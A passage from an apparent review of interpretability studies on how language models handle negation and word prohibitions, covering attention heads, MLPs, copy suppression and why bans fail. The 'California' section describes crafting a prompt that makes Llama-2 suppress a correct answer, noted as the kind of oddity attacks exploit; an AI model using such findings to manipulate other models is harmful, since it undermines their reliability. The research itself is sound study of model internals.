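so that an MLP scores highly only if it favours the correct answer more when the prompt contains the negation. They also compared the negated prompt with a run of the same prompt in which they had disabled attention. The MLPs that ranked in the top ten on both comparisons lay roughly in layers 17 to 25. In the gas example, an SAE feature at layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic". The full sequence therefore runs from "not" and "gas" to "solid", and from "solid" to "metal".

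### What the percentages can show

To check more than a few examples, the researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find tokens related to "not Y" in the logit-lens readings. It searched the ten most promoted tokens from each of layers 10 to 18 and found at least one related token for over 80% of the prompts. The same search of the ten most suppressed tokens found one related to Y for over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both mechanisms and that construction plays the more central role.

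They report no control rate for the annotator. One control would be to give it readings from affirmative prompts and see how often it still finds evidence of "not Y". Another would be to pair each set of readings with a property from a different question. The control rate could be high because the annotator sees 90 tokens per prompt, ten from each of nine layers. If its errors were independent, wrongly accepting 1.8% of tokens would produce "evidence" in about 80% of prompts. The annotator is instructed to leave out doubtful cases, but in the worked example it is given, "Remaining" counts as a sign of "not biodegradable".

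"Solid" and "gas" appear in similar contexts, so a head that attends to "gas" might promote "solid" whether or not the prompt contains "not". Even a perfect annotator would need readings from the affirmative prompts to tell whether this happens.

The share of prompts with a related token peaks at layer 14, where the interventions also did the most damage. Noise with a constant error rate would give the same share at every layer. So attention at that depth very probably carries words relevant to the answer, though it is less certain how much of that is due to the negation.

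The two percentages are also a poor basis for ranking the mechanisms. "Not in Asia" covers far more words than "in Asia", so the annotator is more likely to find a match among the promoted tokens. The most suppressed tokens are also harder to interpret in general, as the researchers note about their SAE features. Most importantly, the count of suppressed tokens misses a common way for a word to lose support. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "frog" in the affirmative prompt and only 0.5 in the negated one, its support for "frog" has dropped by 2.5. But the head still promotes the word slightly, so "frog" won't appear among its ten most suppressed tokens. Comparing the same tokens across each pair of prompts would capture this drop.

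The SAE evidence is more limited. The researchers inspected about 50 features by hand for each of roughly 20 prompts. Of these roughly 1,000 features, they found 13 that were interpretable and promoted a suitable answer, covering 8 of the prompts. One promotes "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that aren't open source, and another promotes "plastic" and "trash" for things that aren't biodegradable. In the remaining cases, either the features weren't interpretable or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The 13 features show that the last stage can work as described, but not that it usually does. A feature that promotes "plastic" may also just represent plastic and have no particular connection to negation.

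### Negation inside factual recall

Two other studies examined negated facts such as "not the capital of Spain", which, unlike "not gas", has no obvious opposite. They found a route that runs through the factual recall pathway.

*How Language Models Compute Negation* (a different paper from Zhou and colleagues' *How Language Models Process Negation*) is a 2026 ICML workshop study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Its abstract reports that the models process negation in stages rather than flipping the answer at the last moment. Negation first becomes part of the information about the relation ("the capital of"), then reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. Later still, the models move away from the original answer, notably by paying less attention to the subject ("Spain"). The abstract gives no effect sizes, so on its own it shows the order of these steps but not how much each one matters.

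Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, describe much the same route. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, which gave 105,048 pairs. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated version, for example "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The average repetition rate ranged from 37% to 71% across eight models. It was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. Some of these repetitions may not be failures of comprehension, though, because hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake.

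For the internal analysis, Yoon and colleagues kept only the prompt pairs in which the model gave a suitable alternative, which left 1,540 pairs for Gemma 3-12B-IT, an instruction-trained model. They then replaced the information flowing between particular groups of words with its value from the other prompt in the pair, and measured what share of the negation's effect this reversed. The share is 0% if the gap between the original answer and the alternative stays as it was in the negated prompt, and 100% if it returns to its value in the original prompt.

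Replacing the information passed directly from "not" to the final position reversed only 1.3% of the effect. Replacing what passed from "not" to the relation words reversed 15% at layers 8 to 11, and replacing what passed from the relation words to the final position reversed 22% at layers 22 to 25. Other words in the prompt contributed just as much at layers 22 to 25, so the relation words aren't the only route. The path from "Spain" to the final position mattered later, at layers 28 to 31, mainly because heads attended less to "Spain" rather than because its vector had changed. One head's attention to the subject fell from 36% in the original prompts to about 9% in the negated ones.

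With negation, Gemma's attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly, rather than promoting it and then pushing it down, so neither hypothesis fits exactly. In terms of Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, negation weakens the step in which heads extract the answer from the subject.

Yoon and colleagues then tested individual components by running negated prompts with five attention heads and 256 MLP neurons reset to their values from the original prompts. They also doubled the change that negation had caused in the neurons. The table shows the resulting change in each answer's natural-log probability and the share of negation's effect that was reversed.

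| Intervention on the negated prompt | Original answer | Alternative | Effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' change | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Restoring random heads and neurons from the same layers reversed only about 2% of the effect, so the selected components matter. They make the original answer less probable and support the alternative. But doubling the neurons' change made the original answer almost 4,000 times less probable and the alternative less probable too. Stronger negation therefore works mainly by suppression in this model, which fits poorly with the claim that construction plays the more central role. The alternative was already the model's answer, so its probability had limited room to rise, but that can't explain why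 it fell.

Within a category such as cities, the neurons also tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, so they don't seem to promote an answer because it fits "not the capital of Spain". If a model's usual alternative is "Paris", it will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain and badly when asked the same about France, whereas a true representation of "not Y" would rule out the original answer in both cases. In line with this, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their usual alternative, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

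The alternatives found in Llama do vary with the property, and include "solid", "America" and "inland". A plausible explanation is that a model promotes a specific alternative when the language has one, as it does for "gas", and otherwise promotes a default. Nobody has yet tested this by running both sets of prompts through the same model with the same methods.

### How far the accounts agree

The studies may well have found the same step. In both kinds of prompt, information about "not" moves first to the words shortly after it that it modifies, and then to the end of the prompt. Those words name a property ("amphibian") in Zhou and colleagues' prompts and a relation ("the capital of") in the factual ones.

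Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation causes at the final position and subtracted this average from the activations of negated prompts. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, subtracting it at layer 24 raised the share of prompts with the original answer from 5% to 42%, so a single direction carries a good part of the negation there. The same subtraction did nothing at layer 24 in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, where it had the greatest effect at layer 13. That is next to the layer that Zhou and colleagues identified in the base model, using different prompts and disabling attention instead. The subtraction was less effective in Qwen3.5-9B than in Gemma, restoring the original answer in only 12% of cases.

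Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcut heads that compete with the negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the mechanism itself is too weak. In 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its answer, doubling the neurons' change reduced repetition from 100% to 59%, while removing what five late heads brought in from the subject reduced it only to 95%. The second result is some evidence that shortcut heads are not the main cause in factual questions, but it involved only five heads, whereas Zhou and colleagues disabled whole layers.

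Training results support the view that the mechanism is weak. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT to match an exaggerated version of its own response to negation, with more exaggeration where it had been more confident of the original answer. The share of negated questions on which it changed its answer rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the others. The change that negation already causes must therefore point in roughly the right direction. However, when they tested whether the model retrieves the original answer more strongly in the cases where it fails, they found no sign of this. It is still not known why the mechanism is too weak only in some cases.

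In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B with invented words, so that the model couldn't use learned associations as a shortcut. According to the abstract, a few SAE features at layer 10 respond to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and the researchers could reverse the model's logical conclusion by intervening on them. Ablating features in the early layers also weakened later representations by about 40%.

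These features can't be constructed representations of "not Y" in the earlier sense, because an invented word has no known alternatives for the model to promote. They are closer to the marker that Llama attaches to "gas" in its early layers. The study adds the possibility that a larger model uses one marker for several kinds of negation, including some without the word "not". The abstract doesn't explain what the 40% measures or whether ablating random features would do less damage. It reports that GPT-2 Small scored near chance on the logical tasks, another reason for caution about the negation heads that Al Mofael and colleagues looked for in that model.

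### Double negation, scope and "seldom"

All of this evidence concerns a single, clearly placed negation. If "not" adds a roughly constant direction to the activations, a second "not" should move them further in that direction, but in logic two negations cancel out. A model that handles "It is not true that a frog is not an amphibian" correctly must do something extra that none of the three accounts covers.

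The nearest evidence comes from negations in separate sentences. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. They assign each sentence a polarity $p$ of $+1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. When both sentences describe the same event, the right answer depends on the product

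$$\rho = p_{\text{assumption}} \times p_{\text{claim}}$$

Two negated sentences give $+1$, so the claim is true. Qwen3-8B answered every question of this kind correctly, and Phi-4 Mini answered 93% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" almost every time, so not all models of this size have this ability.

Doan and colleagues then trained a method to find a small set of directions that carries $\rho$ inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Copying the activations along these directions from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted in over 99% of cases. Directions learned from "did not" also worked for "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that" at least 98% of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, $\rho = +1$ exactly when the answer is true for matching events, so the directions may carry the finished decision rather than the comparison that led to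 it. The separate polarities of the two sentences were easiest to identify a few layers earlier, which is somewhat better evidence for a comparison.

Scope, meaning the part of a sentence that a negation covers, has received even less attention. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) asks models to mark the negation word and the words it covers. In GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, the attention heads with the most influence on these tasks are in the middle to late layers. But marking the scope of a negation is a different task from using it to choose the next word. Doan and colleagues note that their own scheme fails on "No one visited PlaceA". Given that sentence, it predicts "can't be determined" for the claim "John visited PlaceA", although the claim is false. Yoon and colleagues excluded the hard cases, about 17% of their pairs, in which the negation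 no longer covered the whole original statement according to a language-model judge. Most of these contained "never", which adds a reference to time.

Zhou and colleagues list "seldom", "nobody" and "unhappy" among the forms they didn't study. The results for "un-" and "failed to" suggest that some models treat less obvious negations much like "not", but "seldom" differs because it weakens a statement without reversing it. "An animal that seldom leaves the water" doesn't exclude animals that sometimes do, so the model has no clear set of words to suppress and no opposite to construct. A simple test would be to measure how far "seldom" moves the activations along the direction that Yoon and colleagues found for negation. If it moves them less than "not" does, that would suggest that the model treats "seldom" as a weak negation. If it doesn't move them at all, that would suggest some other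 mechanism.

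## How a model suppresses a word it is told not to say

A prohibition, unlike a negation, can require the model to withhold an answer that is still correct. In *Forbidden Facts* (December 2023), an early circuit study of this behavior, Wang and colleagues examined the chat versions of Llama-2, a family of open models Meta released earlier that year. They did most of the detailed work on the smallest, Llama-2-7b-chat. The models are now old, but the study is still the most detailed account of how a model's individual components carry out a prohibition.

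Each prompt contains an instruction to answer in one word without using a particular word, followed by an incomplete fact such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The researchers call a prompt competing if the forbidden word is the correct answer, "California", and pair it with a non-competing prompt that forbids an incorrect answer, such as "Florida". They kept only facts that the model could complete correctly. On average, the odds of the correct answer were more than 1,000 times lower in competing prompts than in the matching non-competing ones.

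When both prompts contain a prohibition, the general effects of having one largely cancel, and the remaining difference depends on which word is forbidden. A simpler design, comparing the competing prompt with one that has no prohibition, would leave those general effects in. Deleting the instruction shortens the prompt, removes the instruction to avoid something, and may make the model less hesitant in general. Any of these changes could affect the activations for reasons unrelated to suppressing "California".

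Even with the control, only the competing prompt mentions "California", so a component that lowers the score of any word already in the prompt would look the same as one that carries out the instruction. Telling them apart would require a third prompt that mentions the answer without forbidding it.

### Finding the components responsible

Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, Wang and colleagues could examine each output $r_i$ separately. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and 32 MLPs (one per layer).

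To measure how much each component contributes to the suppression, the researchers used first-order patching, a restricted form of path patching. They took the sum for one prompt, replaced a single $r_i$ with its value from the matching prompt, left the other 1,056 terms unchanged and recalculated the probability of the correct answer. The method is "first-order" because it counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. If a head also influences the answer by changing what later layers do, the method attributes that effect to the later layers.

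They measured the effects in log-odds:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A thousandfold fall in the odds is a drop of about 6.9 in log-odds. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting value. An answer at 90% falls to 0.9%, but one at 99.9% falls only to about 50%. Raw probabilities hide changes near the extremes. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.9999% looks negligible but is a shift of 9.2 in log-odds. Log-odds are also convenient because the effects of independent components add up. The researchers found that this was only partly true of the components in Llama-2.

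They then found that reproducing the full suppression takes the 35 highest-ranked components, 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs. An earlier version of the abstract gave the number as 41. The change may be due to a software error the researchers discovered late in the project. Their library had been converting the Llama-2 models incorrectly, though they got essentially the same results after fixing it.

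Thirty-five of 1,057 components is a small share, but still a lot for such a simple behaviour. If their effects simply added up to 6.9, the average component would cut the odds of the forbidden word by only about 18%. The number of components involved hardly changes with model size. It is 36 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which has about 5,200 components in total.

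### Suppressor heads

The typical suppressor head does two things. From the last position of the prompt, it attends to the forbidden word in the instruction. It then transforms the vector it finds there and adds the result to the residual stream, pointing away from the direction that would produce the word. The effect on the forbidden word $w$ is roughly

$$\Delta\ell(w) \approx \alpha\; u_w \cdot (W_{OV}\,x_w)$$

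where $\alpha$ is the attention that the head pays to the word, $x_w$ is the vector at the word's position, $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed transformation and $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The logit falls if the product on the right is negative, and it falls further the more attention the head pays.

On average, measurements of the suppressor heads fit this description. The heads give the forbidden token 19.6% of their attention, against a baseline of 0.86%. Their mean suppression score is −1.22, against a baseline of 0.12. A negative suppression score means that a head lowers the forbidden token's score.

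The 28 heads differ in where they attend and what they write, and some, such as L31H27 (head 27 in layer 31), don't follow the average pattern. The researchers focused on the most influential heads and left the seven MLPs unexplained, partly because they had little earlier work on reverse-engineering MLPs to build on.

Other components consistently raise the forbidden word's score when the prompt forbids it. They may just keep the model from being overconfident rather than work against the instruction. A component that raises the word's probability from one in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand would have a large effect in log-odds, but it might never be able to make the word a likely answer.

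### The "California" result

Some suppressor heads lower the score of any word they attend to, and they sometimes attend to words that aren't forbidden. Wang and colleagues searched for the words these heads attended to most and used them to build prompts on which they expected the model to fail. In the best-known example, the prompt asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and does not forbid "California". Llama-2-7b-chat gives the right answer with a probability of 96.3%, but this dropped to 17.7% when the researchers added the irrelevant words "from California" to the general instructions at the start of the prompt.

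That is a fall in the odds by a factor of about 120. An actual prohibition lowers the odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, so a harmless mention of the word had a sizeable part of the effect of banning it. One prompt, chosen because it works, can't establish how large that part usually is. But it does show that the gap in the control matters, because some of the apparent obedience in the competing prompts could be a response to the answer appearing in the prompt.

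In place of the forbidden word, a publicly hosted copy of the model answered "Bay", while the researchers' own copy answered "San Francisco". The researchers' best guess was that the model falls back on its second most likely answer. We would expect this if the model only suppresses the forbidden word, because that removes the leading candidate without strengthening a suitable alternative. Here, the result is an answer that isn't a state. But the guess doesn't explain every case, and the researchers never got the two copies to behave alike.

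### Copy suppression as a possible origin

Attention heads that lower a word's score because it is already in the text are useful even when no word is prohibited. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, a model never trained to follow instructions. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because words that have appeared once tend to appear again. Head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

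The evidence for this mechanism comes partly from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the model's token scores if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token, and for 95.7% of tokens the strongest match was that same token.

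The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept the head's output from an earlier word only if that word was among the 5% the model most expected to come next, and then kept only the part that lowered that word's score. On ordinary web text, this stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. That is unusually high for an explanation of a model component across ordinary text, though the researchers say they can't explain precisely when the head becomes active or how strongly.

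A prohibition meets both conditions that trigger L10H7. In "do not say California", followed by the bridge question, the word is in the prompt and factual recall makes it the expected answer. A copy suppression head would lower the word's score without using "do not". Copy suppression is therefore a plausible origin for Llama-2's suppressor heads and would explain the "California" result, but the link remains a conjecture. The research on GPT-2 shows that such heads exist in a model without instruction training, and the research on Llama-2 shows heads with a similar effect during a prohibition. Neither establishes that the Llama-2 heads do the same job in ordinary text, or that they did so before the model learned to follow instructions.

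Copy suppression also can't fully explain how a chat model follows instructions. If a user writes "say California", the word is again both in the prompt and expected, but the model has to produce it. Depending on the instruction, something must either adjust how strongly the heads act or outweigh them.

L10H7 often suppresses close variants of a word, so "prisons" earlier in the text makes "prison" less likely. If the conjecture is right, suppressor heads like this would help enforce a ban on a word in all its forms, but would also suppress words that the user didn't forbid. L10H7 largely ignores function words such as "of" and "the", so it should do little to enforce a ban on "the".

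### Evidence on why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why copy suppression develops. The heads may exist to reduce overconfidence, since L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident while most other heads make it more so. They may correct for earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or they may counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The last theory can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

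Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide some support for the second theory in *Copying Before Suppression*. They followed Pythia models through training on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should choose "Mary". Early on, the models got worse at this. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though it was improving at predicting text in general. A set of attention heads was copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with their average output on prompts without a repeated name made the models favour "Mary" more.

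The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model was barely involved early in training, when it gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the trained suppressing head's weights into the early model produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought, depending on model size. So copying developed before suppression, as the theory predicts. The order alone doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop, since both could be stages in learning to handle repeated names.

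Researchers have also tested whether such heads distinguish true answers from false ones. Earlier work used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and found that strengthening certain heads led to more correct answers. The heads might have been suppressing false answers specifically, or any answer copied from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B by giving the models true statements to copy, and found that the heads suppressed the correct answers as well. This is close to what happens in the "California" example, and it makes the behaviour of the Llama-2 heads look less like a malfunction, since a head that discourages copying would suppress a copied word even when it is the right answer.

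### Can such a mechanism be fully understood?

Wang and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer the whole circuit and gave up. They went on to argue that there may be no simple explanation to find. They borrowed the idea of computational irreducibility from Stephen Wolfram, who used it for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict except by running them step by step. The argument depends on three premises:

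1. A faithful explanation has to predict what the model will actually say, including its mistakes. For safety purposes, it should cover oddities like the "California" result, since attacks on models exploit such oddities.
2. The mistakes follow no simple pattern. The "California" attack works on some prompts and not on others, and its outcome depends on small details of the setup.
3. A rule that covered every case would be too long to be of use. The researchers doubt that it would fit into 100 pages.

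At least one simple behaviour of a language model would then have no explanation that is both faithful and short. They presented this as a conjecture. They also concluded that interpretability research should aim at concrete uses, because "understanding" is too vague a goal.

Arditi, another interpretability researcher, replied that the "California" attack supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers examined what the heads attend to, used this to design a prompt, and correctly predicted that the model would fail on it. They agreed that this counts as understanding if understanding means predicting some non-trivial part of the behaviour, but they consider an explanation that always predicts the most likely next token out of reach.

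The first premise depends on this very high standard. The account of L10H7 wouldn't meet it either, since it leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. An engineer who knows that mentioning the answer can trigger suppression can test for the problem and perhaps fix it, without being able to list every prompt on which it occurs. The argument is therefore stronger against the hope of guaranteeing a model's behaviour from its circuit than against interpretability in general.

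The third premise has the least support. The researchers acknowledge that it is notoriously difficult to prove a behaviour irreducible, and that failing to find a simple account is not proof. They looked for a short description in terms of individual heads and MLPs, which may be the wrong units, because several heads can share a job and a single head can do several jobs. Yoon and colleagues found that in negated questions, the changes at the final position of Gemma 3-12B-IT were very similar across examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean at layer 22 (identical directions would score 1). If a prohibition also produces a common signal, many of the 35 components may be responding to it, and ranking their separate contributions would not reveal this.

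The choice of task may also have made the heads look messier than they are. Few people ask for a one-word answer and forbid the only correct one, so the model is probably using mechanisms that developed for something else. McDougall and colleagues similarly warn that components can seem to follow a task-specific rule when they actually implement a more general one. Making a word less likely whenever it is both expected and already present is a faulty heuristic for enforcing bans, but quite a reasonable one for avoiding unwanted repetition.

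Finally, the difficulty might be specific to small models of that period. The researchers found no equivalent attack on Llama-2-70b-chat, ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and suggested that bigger models may have cleaner circuits. This is weak evidence, because they didn't search hard on the Llama model and didn't closely examine the internals of any of the three. The 7b and 70b models have a similar number of suppressive components, which gives no sign that the larger model's circuit is simpler, but each of its components could still behave more consistently.

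### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the component-by-component study on a newer model. The closest evidence that later chat models contain the same kind of mechanism comes from *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025). The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step, the MLPs promote all three answers, including those the model has already given. From about layer 28, attention lowers the scores of the answers already given. When the researchers blocked attention to those answers, the MLPs' output changed in a way that indicated they normally amplify the suppression.

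This could explain why 7 of the 35 components in Llama-2 are MLPs. An MLP can't read information from the forbidden word's position, but it can strengthen a signal that attention has already brought to the last position. The comparison is limited because avoiding repetition in a list differs from obeying a ban, and Yan and Jia analysed only lists that were entirely correct.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied an actual prohibition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts with a one-word answer. In the model's last three layers (25 to 27, numbered from 0), attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, and lowers it more when the prompt contains the ban. The MLPs raise the logit with or without the ban. This result and the Llama-2 result can both hold because the two studies measure different things. Rana reports each component's total contribution to the word's logit, while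 first-order patching measures how the contribution differs between two prompts. An MLP that promotes "California" less when the word is forbidden would count as promoting it on the first measure and suppressing it on the second.

Rana's results also don't show whether Qwen has suppressor heads. The baseline omits the instruction, so the comparison includes the general effects of having a prohibition in the prompt. The attention measurements average over all heads, which would hide a small group that attends strongly to the forbidden word. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the word's probability by at most 10 percentage points, so no one layer's attention accounts for most of the effect, but this doesn't show how many heads are involved. Rana leaves patching individual heads to future work.

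*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looks for individual heads that respond consistently to instructions to suppress a concept. But it compares these instructions with prompts that don't mention the concept, so a head could stand out because it responds to any mention of it. A prompt that mentions the concept without forbidding it would help show whether a head responds to the instruction or just to the mention, as it would in the Llama-2 study.

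## When a prohibition fails

A prohibition can fail through insufficient suppression, in which the instruction lowers the forbidden word's score but the rest of the prompt favours the word so strongly that it still scores highest. It can also fail through priming, in which the word becomes more likely because the instruction has to name it.

Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the most direct attempt to distinguish the two. Rana first attributed most failures to priming, but in a corrected version measured the same signs of priming in successful cases and found the main one just as common as in the failures. The figures below are from the corrected version unless otherwise noted.

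### Semantic pressure

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts with one natural single-word answer, divided equally among idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common-sense statements, creative prompts and surreal ones. Each prompt has a plain version, which asks for a one-word answer, and a banned version, which adds an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'beans' in your answer." Qwen answered each banned prompt 16 times with random sampling, for 40,000 answers in total.

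Semantic pressure is the probability that the model would say the word if nothing forbade it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid c_0, s_{<i})$$

Here $c_0$ is the plain prompt and $S(X)$ is the set of token sequences that spell the word $X$. The sum is necessary because "Paris", "paris" and "Paris." are different token sequences, but all would break the ban. $P_1$ is the same sum when the prompt contains the ban. Suppression is $P_0 - P_1$.

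If the ban lowers the word's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, suppression is 0.35, which is insufficient because the model will still say the word more often than not. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, suppression is −0.08, and priming has outweighed any effect of the words "do not".

The measure captures only the net effect of mentioning a word and forbidding it. Suppose that mentioning "beans" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and that forbidding it then lowers the probability to 0.40. The measured suppression would be 0.10, which hides the 0.20 increase from priming. Both versions, like the Llama-2 study, lack a control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

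### How well pressure predicts failure

The fitted curve for the probability of breaking the ban is

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

| Pressure | $-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0$ | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 39% |

The measured failure rates were 5% for prompts with a pressure below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. These are close to the values at the two ends of the curve, 5% at a pressure of 0 and 45% at a pressure of 1, probably because most prompts are near one end or the other. In the first version, 2,109 of the 2,500 prompts fell into the two outer bins. The three middle bins had nearly identical failure rates of 20% to 21%, whereas that version's curve predicted about 31% at a pressure of 0.7. The study therefore gives good evidence that bans fail much more often when the model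 strongly favours the word, but little evidence that the failure rate rises smoothly in between.

Even when Qwen would almost certainly produce the forbidden word without the ban, the ban works more than half the time. Pressure, meaning how predictable the forbidden word is, can't explain why the ban fails on one high-pressure prompt and works on another. The first version of the paper claimed that higher pressure causes more failures, but Rana never varied the pressure of a single question. Rana compared different prompts, such as an idiom and a surreal sentence, which differ in many ways besides pressure.

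### Suppression at equal pressure

Rana compared prompts with similar pressure to find out what separates failures from successes. Among prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or above, suppression averaged 0.90 when the prohibition succeeded and 0.19 when it failed.

Part of this gap follows from how failure is defined, as Rana acknowledges. A prompt counts as a failure when the model says the banned word, which is most likely when the ban has left the word's probability high. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose every prompt had a pressure of 1, the ban left the word with a probability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the model failed whenever that probability was above 0.5. Suppression would average 0.75 in successes and 0.25 in failures. The definition alone would then produce a gap of 0.50, or about 70% of the observed 0.71.

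The banned word keeps an average probability of at most 0.10 when the ban succeeds and at least 0.61 when it fails. This gap suggests that a ban tends either to remove the word almost completely or to leave it as the most likely choice.

The ban could be just as strong in the failures even though suppression is smaller, because the same cut in the odds lowers a probability much less when it starts very close to 1. If a ban always cut the odds by a factor of 1,000, suppression would be 0.93 for a word with a pressure of 0.95 and only 0.09 for one with a pressure of 0.9999. Prompts in the top bin therefore can't be treated as having equal pressure, since small differences near 1 change suppression a lot. Comparing changes in log-odds would show whether the ban's strength differs.

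The first version compared all successes with all failures, regardless of pressure, and reported average suppression of 0.228 for successes and 0.052 for failures. Much of that comparison reflected how likely the word was before the ban. That probability averaged 0.71 in the failing prompts but only 0.30 in the successful ones, so suppression in the successful prompts couldn't have averaged more than 0.30 even if every ban had worked perfectly.

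### The late layers

In the corrected version, Rana measured changes in the forbidden word's raw logit over layers 22 to 27, the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. The MLPs in these layers raised the logit, while attention lowered it. This is consistent with the MLPs supplying the natural answer and attention bringing in the instruction not to use it.

The first version reported these effects as changes in probability. At layer 27, the MLP added 0.39 to the word's probability in failures and 0.10 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.13 in failures and 0.05 in successes. Rana concluded that late MLPs overwhelm the suppression in some failures, and called this "override".

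But the same increase in a word's logit changes its probability by different amounts depending on how likely the word already was. If an MLP adds 2 to the word's logit and leaves the others alone, a word at 1% rises to 7%, a gain of 0.06. A word at 40% rises to 83%, a gain of 0.43. The MLP could therefore appear several times stronger in failures just because the word was already likely when the MLP acted on it. Raw logits avoid this problem, but they can also mislead, because a component that raises every candidate's logit equally has no effect on the answer. To show that the MLPs raise the forbidden word's logit more than those of other candidates, a study would need to measure logit differences.

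Rana also used activation patching, replacing the residual stream in the banned run with its value from the plain run, one layer at a time. Patching the last layer always reproduces the plain run's next-token scores, because the model computes those scores from the final vector at the last position, which the patch replaces. A large effect at that layer is therefore not evidence that it causes failures, since the effect would appear even if the layer did nothing.

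Patching starts to bring the banned word back at around layers 18 to 20. Patching earlier layers has little effect, either because information about the ban has not yet reached the last position or because later attention heads can retrieve it again from the instruction, which is still in the prompt. Once the effect appears, the last position must hold information about the ban that later layers don't fully replace. So the ban begins to shape the answer at that position about two thirds of the way through the network, before the layers that the first version singled out.

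The first version's patching results should have raised doubts. Inserting activations from the plain run into layers 24 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. The prompts in this test had a pressure of at least 0.8, and the model broke the ban in about 46% of its answers to prompts like these, so restoring the plain output should have raised the probability by roughly 0.3 or more. In layers 0 to 22, patching even lowered this probability. Rana took this as a sign that the plain run's activations supported suppression there.

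### What the correction changed

The most important correction concerns priming. In the first version, Rana classified a failure as priming if either the model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not", or the ban raised the word's probability. By this definition, 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) were priming. In one example, the model had to complete "By the ___" without using "book". Its attention score was 0.30 for "book" and 0.11 for "do not", and it answered "book".

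In the first version, Rana didn't report how often successful prompts met the same conditions. In the corrected version, the attention pattern appears in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it doesn't distinguish them. The first version already contained some evidence of this. At high pressure, the average attention score for the forbidden word was 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes, well above the score for "do not" in both groups.

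A suppressor head of the kind found in Llama-2 has to attend to the forbidden word to lower its score, so strong attention to the word may be a sign that the prohibition is working. Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not whether it then promotes or suppresses the word.

The other condition is more informative, because the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. If 20% of prompts fail, which is about the rate in the first version, the failure rate is about 34% among prompts where the ban raised the word's probability and just under 20% among those with the attention pattern. Some of the association with rising probability is automatic, because any increase makes the word more likely to appear.

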